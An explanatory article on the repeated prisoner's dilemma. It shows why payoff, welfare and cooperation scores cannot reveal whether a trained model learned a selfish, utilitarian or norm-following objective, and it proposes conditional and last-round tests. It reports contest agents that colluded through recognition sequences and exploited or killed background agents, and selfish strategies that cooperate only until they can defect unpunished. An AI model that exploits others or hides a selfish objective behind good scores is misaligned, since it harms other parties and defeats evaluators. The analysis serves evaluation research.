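# Why payoff, welfare and cooperation scores do not show which objective a game-playing model learned

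## The game, the scores and the objectives

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, over many rounds. The pair does better when both cooperate, but each player does better in any single round by defecting. Because the same two players keep meeting, each can respond to what the other did before. Biologists and economists have long used the game to study how cooperation arises among self-interested parties. Artificial intelligence researchers use it to train and test learning systems, including large language models, because a small table of points is enough to create a conflict between a player's own gain and the pair's.

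Game-playing models usually learn by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes a choice and receives a number (the reward), and a training algorithm makes choices with high rewards more likely. Suppose a model trained this way scores well. It earns many points, its partner does too, and it cooperates in almost every round. The model may have learned to follow a rule against betraying partners who cooperate, or to make the two players' total as large as it can. It may also have learned to earn points for itself, and cooperate because doing so earns more. These objectives can lead to different choices when the partner or the payoffs change, so which one the model learned affects how it is likely to behave outside the games it trained on.

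### A game of giving

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) gave a small language model the following payoffs in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*. Each cell shows the model's points first, then the opponent's.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Model cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Model defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The model earns one point more by defecting, whatever the opponent does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the opponent cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the opponent defects. The same is true for the opponent. If both defect, each gets 1 point instead of the 3 they would each get if both cooperated.

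The usual prisoner's dilemma meets two conditions. First, the lone defector must get the highest payoff, followed by mutual cooperators, mutual defectors and the lone cooperator (here 4, 3, 1 and 0), as in *From extortion to generosity* (2013). Second, mutual cooperation must produce the largest total, a requirement in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (2024). Here the totals are 6 for mutual cooperation, 4 when one player defects and 2 for mutual defection. The order of payoffs does not guarantee the second condition. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, also studies prisoner's dilemmas in which two players who take turns exploiting each other earn more than two who always cooperate. Raising the lone defector's payoff from 4 to 7 would produce such a game, because 7 + 0 is more than 3 + 3.

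The table is simpler to read if each player starts the round with 1 point. A player who cooperates gives up 1 point, and the other player receives 3. Two cooperators each end up with 1 − 1 + 3 = 3; a lone cooperator ends up with 1 − 1 = 0 and the partner with 1 + 3 = 4; two defectors keep their 1. This is the donation game, in which the giver loses *c* and the receiver gains a larger amount *b*. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (Baek, Jeong and colleagues, 2016) adds *c* to every payoff so that none is negative. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, this gives the numbers above.

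The game of giving is convenient because a move has the same effect whatever the other player does in that round. Cooperating always lowers the model's score by 1, raises the opponent's by 3, and so raises the total by 2. Many studies use other payoffs. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) uses a standard prompt that gives each player 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. With those payoffs, cooperating against a cooperator lowers the model's score by 2 and raises the total by 1, while cooperating against a defector lowers the model's score by 1 and raises the total by 3. The model's incentives then depend on its guess about the opponent's next move, so an observer who wants to know which incentive the model responds to has to work out that guess as well.

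### States, policies and strategies

A round is one simultaneous choice by both players, and an episode is one complete repeated game. Episodes vary a great deal in length. The prompt in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* announces 10 rounds, while Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, let simpler learning programs play 10,000. Other designs leave the length to chance: as Malik (2020), in *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, explains, if another round follows with probability *w*, the expected length is 1/(1 − *w*), so a 90% chance of continuing gives ten rounds on average. (Usage is not uniform. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* an "episode" is a batch of rounds that starts from a random previous round and ends when the algorithm updates the model.)

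The state is the information the model conditions on when it chooses a move. In the simplest case, this is the pair of moves from the previous round, which gives four states: CC, CD, DC and DD, where C is cooperate and D is defect. The model's own move comes first, so CD means that the model cooperated and the opponent defected. The opponent sees that same round as DC, as *Pure Strategy Best Responses to Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games* (2019) makes explicit. This is easy to get wrong when reading logs of play.

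A language model can condition on more than four states, because anything in its prompt may influence it. The prompt in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* includes the whole history of play and the total number of rounds, so a model can work out how many remain. A second version of the prompt keeps the payoffs but renames the moves as cooperating fairly and exploiting the other person. By contrast, Tennant and colleagues' 2025 experiments showed only the last round and labelled the moves "action1" and "action2", to keep the model from relying on what it had learned about the prisoner's dilemma in earlier training.

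A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. With the four states above, it consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one after each outcome. A strategy is a named rule for the whole repeated game, and the best-known strategies can also be written as five such probabilities. In the table, 1 means certain cooperation and 0 means certain defection.

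| Strategy | Rule | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | Cooperate whatever happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always Defect | Defect whatever happened | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-Tat | Copy the opponent's last move | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grim | Cooperate until somebody defects, then defect for good | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-Stay-Lose-Shift | Repeat the last move if it earned 3 or 4, otherwise switch | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
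| Random | Toss a fair coin | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Tit-for-Tat, Grim and Win-Stay-Lose-Shift normally open with cooperation, and two copies of any one of them then keep cooperating unless a player defects by accident. After such an error, two Tit-for-Tat players take turns defecting, because each copies the other's last move. Two Grim players never cooperate again. Two Win-Stay-Lose-Shift players both defect in the next round, both get a low payoff, and return to cooperation in the round after that. Grim and Win-Stay-Lose-Shift differ in only one entry of the table, but Baek and colleagues class Grim as a strategy that ends up defecting against itself once errors can happen and Win-Stay-Lose-Shift as one that keeps cooperating.

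A real model's policy may match one of these rules exactly, roughly or not at all. A player that roughly matches a rule is usually said to tremble, meaning that it follows the rule but occasionally makes the move the rule forbids. A Tit-for-Tat player with a 5% tremble rate has the policy 0.95, 0.05, 0.95, 0.05. A model that cooperates with probability 0.7 in every state is not close to any of these rules.

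### Three scores

Studies of such models commonly report one or more of three scores. Own payoff is the model's average payoff per round. Collective welfare is the sum of both players' payoffs, usually also per round. The pooled cooperation rate is the share of all the model's choices that were cooperative, regardless of earlier moves.

For example, in ten rounds against Always Defect, a Tit-for-Tat player cooperates once for 0 points and then defects nine times for 1 point each. Its payoff is 0.9 per round, and its pooled cooperation rate is 10%. The opponent gets 4 + 9 = 13 points, or 1.3 per round, so collective welfare is 2.2 per round.

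In the game of giving, each cooperative move by either player adds 2 to a minimum collective welfare of 2. Welfare per round therefore equals 2 plus twice the average number of cooperators, which in the example is 2 + 2 × 0.1 = 2.2. Nowak notes that in the donation game generally, average payoff rescaled to run from 0 to 1 equals the population's average cooperation rate. A study that reports both high welfare and high cooperation by both players therefore reports the same measurement twice. With the 5, 3, 1, 0 payoffs, the two measures can diverge slightly, because the first cooperator in a round adds more to the total than the second.

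### Objectives written as rewards

An objective is what the policy's choices serve. To train a model towards an objective, a developer writes it down as a reward. Let $R^M_t$ be the model's points in round $t$ and $R^O_t$ the opponent's. The selfish reward is the model's own payoff:

$$r_t = R^M_t$$

The utilitarian reward, named after the moral theory that judges acts by the total welfare they produce, is the sum:

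$$r_t = R^M_t + R^O_t$$

The norm-following or deontological reward takes its name from theories that judge an act by whether it breaks a rule. The rule here is "do not defect against a player who has just cooperated", and breaking it costs 3:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} -3 & \text{if the model defects in round } t \text{ and the opponent cooperated in round } t-1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

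Tennant and colleagues introduced the utilitarian and norm-following rewards in this form in their 2023 paper and later applied them to language models. Filling in the payoffs gives the values below. The left-hand column lists the moves in the current round, with the model's move first.

| Moves now | Own payoff | Sum of payoffs | Norm, opponent cooperated last round | Norm, opponent defected last round |
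|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| CD | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| DC | 4 | 4 | −3 | 0 |
| DD | 1 | 2 | −3 | 0 |

The norm columns contain no points from the game. The norm-following reward depends only on the model's present move and the opponent's previous one. For a model trained on this reward alone, the size of the penalty is fairly arbitrary, because the two moves rank the same way with any positive penalty. (The 2023 paper used 5, to keep the signal about as large as the biggest payoff in its games.) The size matters when a developer adds the penalty to the model's own payoff, as one of the mixed rewards in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* does. Defecting gains 1 point in the current round, so a penalty smaller than 1 would not deter a model that considers only that round.

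The right-hand column is all zeros, which means the norm leaves open what to do after the opponent defects. A model that always retaliates and a model that always forgives both get the maximum norm-following reward. In terms of the four probabilities, the norm requires cooperation after CC and DC and allows any probability of cooperation after CD and DD. Always Cooperate and Tit-for-Tat both comply. Grim and Win-Stay-Lose-Shift do not, because both defect after DC, when the opponent has just cooperated and the model has just defected. Tennant and colleagues also defined a "kindness" reward, which does cover play after the opponent defects because it rewards every cooperative move.

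A model's own payoff is its training reward if it was trained to be selfish. The 2023 paper points out that collective welfare is likewise the training reward for a utilitarian model. None of the three scores measures what a norm-following model was trained to do.

Knowing the reward does not settle which objective the model acquired either. A reward selects among behaviours only in the situations that came up in training, and several objectives may recommend the behaviour it selects. The instructions in the prompt are no more reliable as evidence. The core training prompt in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* asks for the move that would achieve the highest possible score in points, although some of the rewards gave no credit for points. Training can also produce behaviour that the reward does not favour. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, analyse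 simple learners that receive only their own payoff in a donation game without repetition, where defection is always the better move. If the learners start with optimistic estimates and try random moves too seldom, they can settle into cooperating more than half the time. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, this can happen whenever the share of random moves is below about 42%. The learners keep cooperating because they have not explored enough to find out that it loses them points.

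### Selfish now or selfish over the whole episode

"Maximise your own payoff" is ambiguous in a repeated game. A myopic selfish player maximises only its payoff in the current round, and since defecting always earns 1 more than cooperating, it always defects. A strategic player maximises its payoff over the whole episode and takes into account how the opponent will respond, so its moves depend on who the opponent is.

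Defecting against Tit-for-Tat saves the strategic player 1 point now but loses it a gift of 3 points in the next round, because the opponent copies the defection. The discount factor, γ, is the weight the player gives to a point one round later. It is 0 for a player who ignores the future and close to 1 for a patient one. Cooperating earns more if 3γ is greater than 1, so the threshold is one third. Geng and colleagues derive the general condition, γ > *c*/*b*, and find that a learner facing Tit-for-Tat moves to Always Cooperate above this threshold and to Always Defect below it. Similarly, if the game may end after any round, a player who values all points equally should cooperate with Tit-for-Tat when the chance of another round is above one third.

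The threshold for γ depends on the opponent. In a pair of Win-Stay-Lose-Shift players, a single defection gains 1 point but turns the next round from mutual cooperation into mutual defection, a loss of 2, so cooperation is the better choice only if γ exceeds one half. In a pair of Grim players, the loss of 2 recurs in every later round, and the threshold falls back to one third. Always Cooperate, Always Defect and Random do not respond to the other player's moves, so the strategic player defects against them in every round, as the myopic player does.

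A known last round also changes which strategy earns the most. Over ten rounds against Tit-for-Tat, cooperating throughout earns 30 points and defecting throughout earns 13, but cooperating nine times and then defecting earns 31, because the opponent has no later round in which to retaliate. A strategic model can exploit this only if its state includes the number of rounds remaining.

Looking ahead also changes what a utilitarian player should do. Within a single round, cooperating always adds 2 to the total, so a utilitarian player with no foresight would always cooperate. But a Win-Stay-Lose-Shift opponent that has just earned 4 points by defecting accidentally will keep defecting for as long as the utilitarian cooperates, and the total will stay at 4 per round. If the utilitarian defects once, the total drops to 2 for that round, the opponent switches to cooperating, and both can then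 cooperate for a total of 6 per round. With three or more rounds left, a player who cares only about the total should defect.

An objective determines a policy only in combination with an opponent, a set of payoffs and a horizon, so the utilitarian objective should not be equated with Always Cooperate, or the selfish one with Always Defect. Against Tit-for-Tat, in a long game with no known end, a patient player that values only its own points does best by cooperating in all four states. The utilitarian player does the same there, and this policy does not violate the norm.

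## Why different objectives earn the same scores

Players with different objectives can follow the same policy against Tit-for-Tat and so earn the same scores. Models with quite different policies can also earn the same scores. In the game of giving, this follows from how the points add up.

### Two rates determine every payoff

Let $x$ be the share of rounds in which the model cooperates, and $y$ the share in which its opponent does. In each round the model starts with 1 point, loses 1 if it cooperates and gains 3 if the opponent cooperates. Its average over an episode is therefore

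$$\text{own payoff} = 1 + 3y - x$$

By the same reasoning the opponent averages $1 + 3x - y$, and adding the two gives the earlier relation between welfare and cooperation:

$$\text{collective welfare} = 2 + 2(x + y)$$

These equations hold for any two players and any number of rounds, whatever the players remember or want. If the model cooperates in 80% of rounds and the opponent in 60%, the model averages 2.0 points, the opponent 2.8, and welfare is 4.8. These scores don't depend on which rounds they cooperated in or what happened just before. *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* (2022) likewise derives a player's long-run payoff in the donation game from the two players' cooperation rates.

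The cooperation rates can also be calculated from the payoffs. The model's cooperation rate is its own payoff plus three times the opponent's, minus 4, all divided by 8. In the example, this is (2.0 + 3 × 2.8 − 4)/8 = 0.8. If a study reports both payoffs, welfare and both cooperation rates, only two of those five scores are independent measurements.

A model's payoff alone is a poor guide to its behaviour, because the opponent's cooperation rate affects that payoff three times as much as the model's own rate does. A model can average 3 points by always cooperating with an opponent who always cooperates, or by never cooperating with an opponent who cooperates in two rounds out of three.

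### Payoffs for which the two rates are not enough

The equations work because cooperating lowers the model's own payoff by the same amount whatever the opponent does. Let $R$ be the payoff for mutual cooperation, $P$ for mutual defection, $T$ for the lone defector and $S$ for the lone cooperator. This condition can be written as $R + P = T + S$, which *Adaptive dynamics of direct reciprocity with N rounds of memory* (2024) calls equal gains from switching. The game of giving meets it, since 3 + 1 = 4 + 0, but the common payoffs $T = 5$, $R = 3$, $P = 1$ and $S = 0$ do not, since 3 + 1 is less than 5 + 0.

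For payoffs in general, one more quantity comes in: the share of rounds in which both players cooperate, here called $m$.

$$\text{own payoff} = P + (S-P)\,x + (T-P)\,y + (R+P-S-T)\,m$$

With the payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0, this becomes $1 - x + 4y - m$, and welfare is $2 + 3(x+y) - 2m$. Consider two pairs of players in which each player cooperates in half the rounds. If the players in a pair take turns cooperating, $m$ is 0 and welfare is 5 per round. If they cooperate in the same rounds, $m$ is one half and welfare is 4. So in this game the payoffs also depend on how often both players cooperate in the same round, which the cooperation rates alone do not show.

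More cooperation can lower welfare in games where players earn the most by taking turns exploiting each other, such as the variant that gives a lone defector 7 points. According to *Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games* (2021), the best pattern there is for one player to cooperate in even rounds and the other in odd rounds. The two players together earn 7 points per round with a cooperation rate of 50%, while a pair that always cooperates earns 6. In Nowak's simulations, populations reached whichever of the two patterns earned more, provided that the populations were large, mutation was frequent and players could remember two rounds. A pair with a low cooperation rate in such a game may therefore be doing as well as it can.

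Welfare and cooperation scores can also rank outcomes differently when players or institutions give up points to promote cooperation. Han, Duong and Perc (2024), in *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare*, simulated populations of 50 players of a one-round prisoner's dilemma who tended to imitate whoever earned more. In one version, some players gave up a point to punish defectors, and in another, some gave up a point to reward cooperators. Punishment usually produced more cooperation, but reward usually produced more welfare, because punishment takes points from both the punisher and the punished player.

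They then let an outside institution pay for the incentives and subtracted its spending from welfare. When the institution had to spend about 1.4 points for every point of reward that reached a cooperator, welfare was highest with only about half the population cooperating. When each point spent on punishment took 3 from a defector, welfare was highest at about 80% cooperation. Stronger incentives could have raised cooperation to nearly 100% in both cases, but the extra spending would have exceeded the extra benefit. *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (2025) argues that research on cooperation often overlooks welfare. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) treats welfare as the quantity to maximise in both donation and public goods games.

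These results come from models of imitation, not from trained networks. But the cooperation rate would leave out the same loss in any test where players can give up some of their own payoff to punish or reward others.

### More unknowns than scores

Even where payoffs add information, they are not enough to recover a policy. The frequencies of CC, CD, DC and DD add up to 1, so any three of them determine the fourth. *Payoff Control in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018) gives each player's average payoff as the sum of the four payoffs, each multiplied by its frequency. The cooperation rates are also sums of these frequencies, CC plus CD for the model and CC plus DC for the opponent. However many scores a study reports, they therefore contain at most three independent numbers.

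A policy that depends on the previous round has five unknowns, counting the first move, as in *Reactive learning strategies for iterated games* (2019). In a long game, the first move has little direct effect on the average scores, but the other four unknowns still outnumber the three scores.

The shortfall is in fact larger. Suppose that an observer knows the opponent's policy exactly and that the game is long enough for the frequencies to settle. Write $v_s$ for the frequency of state $s$, $p_s$ for the model's probability of cooperating in that state and $q_s$ for the opponent's. Both players cooperate in the next round with probability $p_s q_s$, and only the model cooperates with probability $p_s(1-q_s)$. Once the frequencies have settled, this gives

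$$v_{CC} = \sum_s v_s\, p_s\, q_s \qquad\qquad v_{CD} = \sum_s v_s\, p_s\,(1-q_s)$$

The matching equations for DC and DD follow from these two and the opponent's policy, so the observer has only two independent equations for the model's four unknown rates.

If the opponent ignores the past, $q_s$ is the same in every state, and the two equations reduce to one. Against an opponent who tosses a fair coin, Tit-for-Tat, Win-Stay-Lose-Shift and a player who also tosses a fair coin all produce each of the four outcomes in a quarter of the rounds. Each earns 2 points per round and cooperates half the time, although their responses to the previous round differ and in some states are opposite.

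### Three reasons to cooperate with Tit-for-Tat

Since Tit-for-Tat copies the model's last move, both players cooperate at the same rate, $x$, in a long game. The model's own payoff is then $1 + 2x$ and welfare is $2 + 4x$, so all three scores depend only on $x$. A model that cooperates in every round earns 3 points per round, and so does its opponent.

A utilitarian model cooperates because 6 is the highest total possible in a round. A norm-following model cooperates because its opponent has always cooperated in the round before, though the norm does not cover the first move, so the model can open with either move. A strategic model cooperates if it gives enough weight to the next round.

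The threshold of one third, which came earlier from looking at a single defection, holds for any plan the model might adopt. Let $c_t$ be 1 if the model cooperates in round $t$ and 0 if it defects. Tit-for-Tat makes the model's move from the round before, and opens with cooperation, so set $c_0 = 1$. With discount factor $\gamma$, in a game with no known end, the plan is worth

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1}\,(1 - c_t + 3c_{t-1}) \;=\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma} + 3 + (3\gamma - 1)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1} c_t$$

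In the last term, as in the earlier comparison, each cooperative move gives up 1 point now and gains $3\gamma$ in the next round. The best plan is therefore to always cooperate if $\gamma$ is above one third and never to cooperate if it is below. At exactly one third, all plans are worth the same. So a strategic player who weights the next round at one third or more can cooperate in every round without doing worse by its own standard.

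With the payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0, a player facing Tit-for-Tat does best by always cooperating only if $\gamma$ is at least two thirds. If $\gamma$ is between one quarter and two thirds, the player does best by alternating. It defects for 5 points, then cooperates for 0 points so that its partner cooperates again.

Full cooperation with Tit-for-Tat is evidence against a myopic selfish objective, because a myopic player would have defected, earning 4 points in the first round and 1 in each later round. But full cooperation does not distinguish a patient selfish player from one that cares about the total or the norm. A longer test would not help, because all three objectives would lead the player to keep cooperating.

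### Differences in states that never occur

The same thing happens when a model plays against a copy of itself, a common way to train and test such systems. Any two players chosen from Always Cooperate, Tit-for-Tat, Grim and Win-Stay-Lose-Shift, including two of the same kind, cooperate in every round if neither makes an error. They average 3 points each, with a welfare of 6 and a cooperation rate of 100%.

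The four strategies differ in what they do after CD, DC and DD, and those states never occur. A deterministic rule specifies a first move and a response to each of the four outcomes. With two choices for each of these five entries, there are 32 possible rules. A perfect record in self-play fixes the first move and the move after CC, which leaves 8 rules that fit equally well. If the policy can be probabilistic, the other three entries can take any values between 0 and 1.

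The norm-following reward does not distinguish the four rules either. Grim and Win-Stay-Lose-Shift break the norm only after DC, which they never reach. They are therefore never penalised, and a developer would see a perfect score of zero for all four. During training too, once a model in self-play has settled into mutual cooperation, no reward directly affects the behaviour that distinguishes these rules.

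### Scores for one opponent at a time

Payoffs can show a good deal about how a model responds to its partner if the opponents are simple and the observer looks at each one separately. Always Cooperate has a cooperation rate of 1, so a model earns $1 + 3 - x$, or $4 - x$, against it. Against Always Defect, the model earns $1 - x$.

Against Always Cooperate, every defection after the first round violates the norm, so the model's payoff directly measures how often it breaks the norm. A model that averages 3.2 points over a long game has defected in about 20% of rounds. The payoff against Always Defect measures how often the model keeps cooperating with a player who never cooperates.

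The scores against Always Cooperate and Always Defect together separate some of the objectives. A strategic or myopic selfish model should earn 4 and 1, respectively. A utilitarian should earn 3 and 0, because cooperating adds 2 to the total even against a defector. A norm-follower should earn 3 against Always Cooperate and anything from 0 to 1 against Always Defect. A norm-follower that always forgives therefore earns the same scores as the utilitarian, and some objectives cannot be told apart even when the whole policy is known.

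Averaging over the opponents removes most of this information. The three models below each play equally long games against the two opponents. The third is a reversed Tit-for-Tat, which plays the opposite of its opponent's last move.

| Model | Own payoff against Always Cooperate | Own payoff against Always Defect | Average own payoff | Average welfare | Pooled cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
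| Tit-for-Tat | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 50% |
| Random | 3.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 50% |
| Reversed Tit-for-Tat | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 50% |

These long-run averages ignore the first round. One model rewards cooperation, one ignores it and one exploits it, yet all the averages are equal. Looking only at a model's own payoff can hide even larger differences. With Tit-for-Tat as a third opponent, Always Cooperate earns 3, 0 and 3 and Always Defect earns 4, 1 and 1, so both average 2.

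Against some opponents, the model's own payoff cannot show which objective it learned. Suppose an opponent always cooperates after the model cooperates, and cooperates two thirds of the time after the model defects. By defecting, the model saves 1 point but lowers its chance of receiving 3 points in the next round by a third, so it loses an average of 1 point there. In a long game it averages 3 points whatever it does. Malik lists similar rules for the 5, 3, 1, 0 payoffs that hold the other player's average at 1, 7/3 or 3.

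Fingerprinting is an established method for identifying strategies from their results against a range of opponents. Tsang (2010), in *The Parametrized Probabilistic Finite State Transducer Probe Game Player Fingerprint Model*, explains that an earlier version used expected scores and could fail to distinguish very different strategies. He attributes its problems to averaging over an infinitely long game, which gives no weight to any finite number of rounds. For example, against an opponent who occasionally defects at random, the strategy Grim eventually starts defecting and never stops, so its long-run average score is the same as that of Always Defect, however long it cooperated first. Tsang's version gives some weight to every length of game and records, instead of the score, how often each pair of moves occurs. But he proves that some players remain indistinguishable if the opponents respond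 only to the last move.

Tournaments have usually ranked strategies by average score. *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2020) describes Robert Axelrod's two early computer tournaments for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each entry played all the others, a copy of itself and a random player. Tit-for-Tat had the highest average score in both. A team from the University of Southampton won an anniversary tournament in 2004 by submitting 60 strategies that could recognise each other, most of which sacrificed their own points to raise the score of one member. A table of scores by opponent would have revealed this arrangement.

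### High scores in richer games

Something similar happened in a 2023 contest for artificial agents, which used games from Melting Pot, a collection of simple two-dimensional video games in which several agents share resources, trade favours or fight. Teams submitted agents for four of the games, including a version of the prisoner's dilemma (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024, *Melting Pot Contest*). The organisers mixed these agents with unfamiliar ones of their own, called the background population, in 51 situations that the teams had not seen. The submitted agents were in the majority in some situations and in the minority in others.

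The contest organisers wanted to measure how well agents achieve their goals in ways that also promote social welfare. They ranked the 23 final teams by the submitted agents' average return alone. Eight teams beat the best existing baseline. But teams whose own agents did well often left the background agents with poor returns. In one recorded game about territory, two submitted agents killed the only background agent and then shared the land.

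The winning team wrote its policies by hand for each game rather than training them, so nobody had to infer their objective from the scores. In the territory game, according to the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*, the winning agents opened with a fixed sequence of moves that let them recognise each other, much as the Southampton strategies had, and then treated everyone else as an opponent. In another game, where apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, some submitted agents started cleaning so that reciprocating background agents would join in, and then left to eat.

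The ranking was statistically sound. The teams' confidence intervals hardly overlapped, and the order stayed the same when the organisers discarded the best and worst quarter of runs. More episodes would have measured the same quantity more precisely, but the organisers cared about a different one.

*Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the results to estimate what each entry was good at. The organisers had labelled each of the 51 situations with the social abilities it called for, such as reciprocity or following a convention. The reanalysis kept seven of the 16 labels, dropping duplicates and any label that was not associated with lower scores. Most entries had played 80 episodes per situation. The reanalysis averaged these in blocks of five, which gave 16 scores per situation, or 816 per entry, and fitted its model to 80% of them.

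The model assumes that an entry's expected score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is a product of seven factors, one per label:

$$\text{expected score} = \prod_{j=1}^{7} f_j, \qquad f_j = \begin{cases} \theta_j & \text{if the situation has label } j \\ \rho & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the entry's estimated ability for that label, and $\rho$ is a "base chance" that reflects how well the entry does when the label is absent. The model multiplies the factors, so strength in one ability cannot fully make up for weakness in another.

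The highest-scoring entry had an estimated reciprocity ability of 0.42 and a base chance of 0.84, so adding the reciprocity label to a situation halved its expected score. For an entry from the study's team 4, the estimates were 0.83 and 0.81, so the label made almost no difference. Higher-scoring entries tended to have higher base chances, which suggests that much of their advantage came from situations that did not require abilities such as reciprocity. But the top entry also had an estimated ability of 0.97 in situations where it was a visitor, compared with 0.52 for the team 4 entry, and the entries hardly differed in forgiveness or teaching.

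These estimates are weaker evidence about motives than the word "ability" suggests. Tešić and colleagues inferred them from the same returns that produced the ranking, so a high reciprocity figure means that an entry kept scoring well in situations labelled as needing reciprocity, possibly without reciprocating. Some labels applied to only a few situations, and the model did not account for differences between the four games, so a low reciprocity figure may partly reflect poor performance in one game. Trivedi and colleagues, for example, found the top entry particularly weak in the prisoner's dilemma. The returns of the background agents are more direct evidence, since they show how the submitted agents affected others.

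The organisers concluded that future contests should use several measures of welfare. A successor contest, for language-model agents that play out social situations in text, changed the score instead. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) defines the new score as the proportion of agents in the mixed population that play jointly cooperative strategies. An entry can no longer win by exploiting outsiders. But the designers also chose situations in which an agent can achieve its own goal only by finding gains for everyone. This is a reasonable way to test whether an agent can cooperate, but a selfish agent that is good at spotting such gains should earn the same score as one that values them for the others' sake.

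## Splitting cooperation by what happened before

Suppose Tit-for-Tat, the reversed Tit-for-Tat and a model that tosses a coin each play a long giving game against an opponent who also tosses a coin every round. All three get the same scores, but they respond differently to the opponent's last move.

| Model | Own payoff | Welfare | Pooled cooperation rate | Cooperation after opponent's cooperation | Cooperation after opponent's defection | Rounds that break the norm |
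|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-Tat | 2.0 | 4.0 | 50% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Reversed Tit-for-Tat | 2.0 | 4.0 | 50% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Random | 2.0 | 4.0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |

The last column is the share of all rounds in which the model defects just after the opponent has cooperated. Half of all rounds follow one in which this opponent cooperated. The reversed Tit-for-Tat defects in all of those rounds, the coin-tosser in half and Tit-for-Tat in none. The three models have identical scores, but a developer who wanted them to follow the norm would see from this column that Tit-for-Tat succeeded completely and the reversed Tit-for-Tat failed completely.

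The two columns before it contain conditional cooperation rates, which are easy to calculate from a log of play. The first is the model's cooperation rate in rounds that immediately follow a cooperative move by the opponent, and the second is its rate in rounds that immediately follow a defection. The opening round has no previous move, so it needs a separate count.

The reverse can happen too, with one policy producing very different scores. Let $a$ be the model's cooperation rate after cooperation, $b$ its rate after defection, and $y$ the opponent's cooperation rate. In a long game, the pooled rate is

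$$x = a\,y + b\,(1-y)$$

A model with $a$ = 0.9 and $b$ = 0.3 has a pooled rate of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.78 if the opponent cooperates 80% of the time, and 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.42 if the opponent cooperates 20% of the time. Someone who saw only the pooled rates might well think they came from two different models.

Opponents who reciprocate make this worse. They cooperate more with a cooperative model, which gives that model more chances to reciprocate and raises its pooled rate further. A small difference between two policies can then become a large difference between their pooled rates.

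### What each objective predicts

The next table gives the predictions for the game of giving, under the assumption that the opponent is at least as likely to cooperate after the model cooperates as after it defects. This holds for Always Cooperate, Always Defect, Random, Tit-for-Tat and Grim, but not for Win-Stay-Lose-Shift, so a utilitarian may have to defect once to bring that opponent back to cooperation.

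In the third column of predictions, the model has defected at least twice in a row and the opponent has cooperated each time. One such round is not enough because the players choose at the same time, so the opponent cannot retaliate against a defection until the next round.

| Objective | After the opponent's cooperation | After the opponent's defection | After its own unpunished defections | In an announced last round |
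|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm-following | Cooperate | **No prediction** | Cooperate | Cooperate if the opponent has just cooperated, otherwise **no prediction** |
| Utilitarian | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Strategic | **No prediction** unless the opponent is known | **No prediction** unless the opponent is known | Defect | Defect |
| Myopic selfish | Defect | Defect | Defect | Defect |

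The strategic player's gaps are easy to fill when the opponent responds only to the model's last move. Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability $q_C$ after the model cooperates and $q_D$ after it defects. Cooperating costs the model 1 point now and raises its expected payoff in the next round by $3(q_C - q_D)$. With discount factor $\gamma$, it should therefore cooperate, in any round but the last, if

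$$\gamma\,(q_C - q_D) > \tfrac{1}{3}$$

This condition does not depend on the opponent's last move. A patient strategic player who knows it faces Tit-for-Tat should cooperate even after Tit-for-Tat has defected, because that is how it gets the next 3 points. Retaliation alone is therefore not a sign of a strategic objective. It makes sense for a strategic player who is unsure about the opponent and takes a defection as evidence that cooperating will not raise its score.

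An opponent who reciprocates, such as Tit-for-Tat, separates the myopic player from the other three, provided that the strategic player is patient.

A model that usually defects after its opponent defects is not behaving as a utilitarian, although it may be following the norm. If it usually cooperates there, it may have either objective. If it also cooperates everywhere else, it matches both rows of the table, and only a change in the payoffs can show which objective it has.

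A strategic player whose defections have gone unpunished will keep defecting, because it has found an opponent it can exploit. A norm-follower or a utilitarian should return to cooperation in the same situation, whatever led it to defect. But a model that never defects will not reach this situation without the tester's help.

### The last round

The last round also distinguishes these objectives, even after an ordinary history of play. A strategic player that has cooperated with Tit-for-Tat in every earlier round defects in the last one, because Tit-for-Tat can no longer retaliate.

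The other objectives give no reason to switch from cooperating to defecting. The norm does not depend on how many rounds remain, cooperating still adds 2 to the total, and a myopic player would already have been defecting. So if a model cooperates with a cooperative partner for nine rounds and defects in the tenth, its behaviour fits a strategic objective but not the other three.

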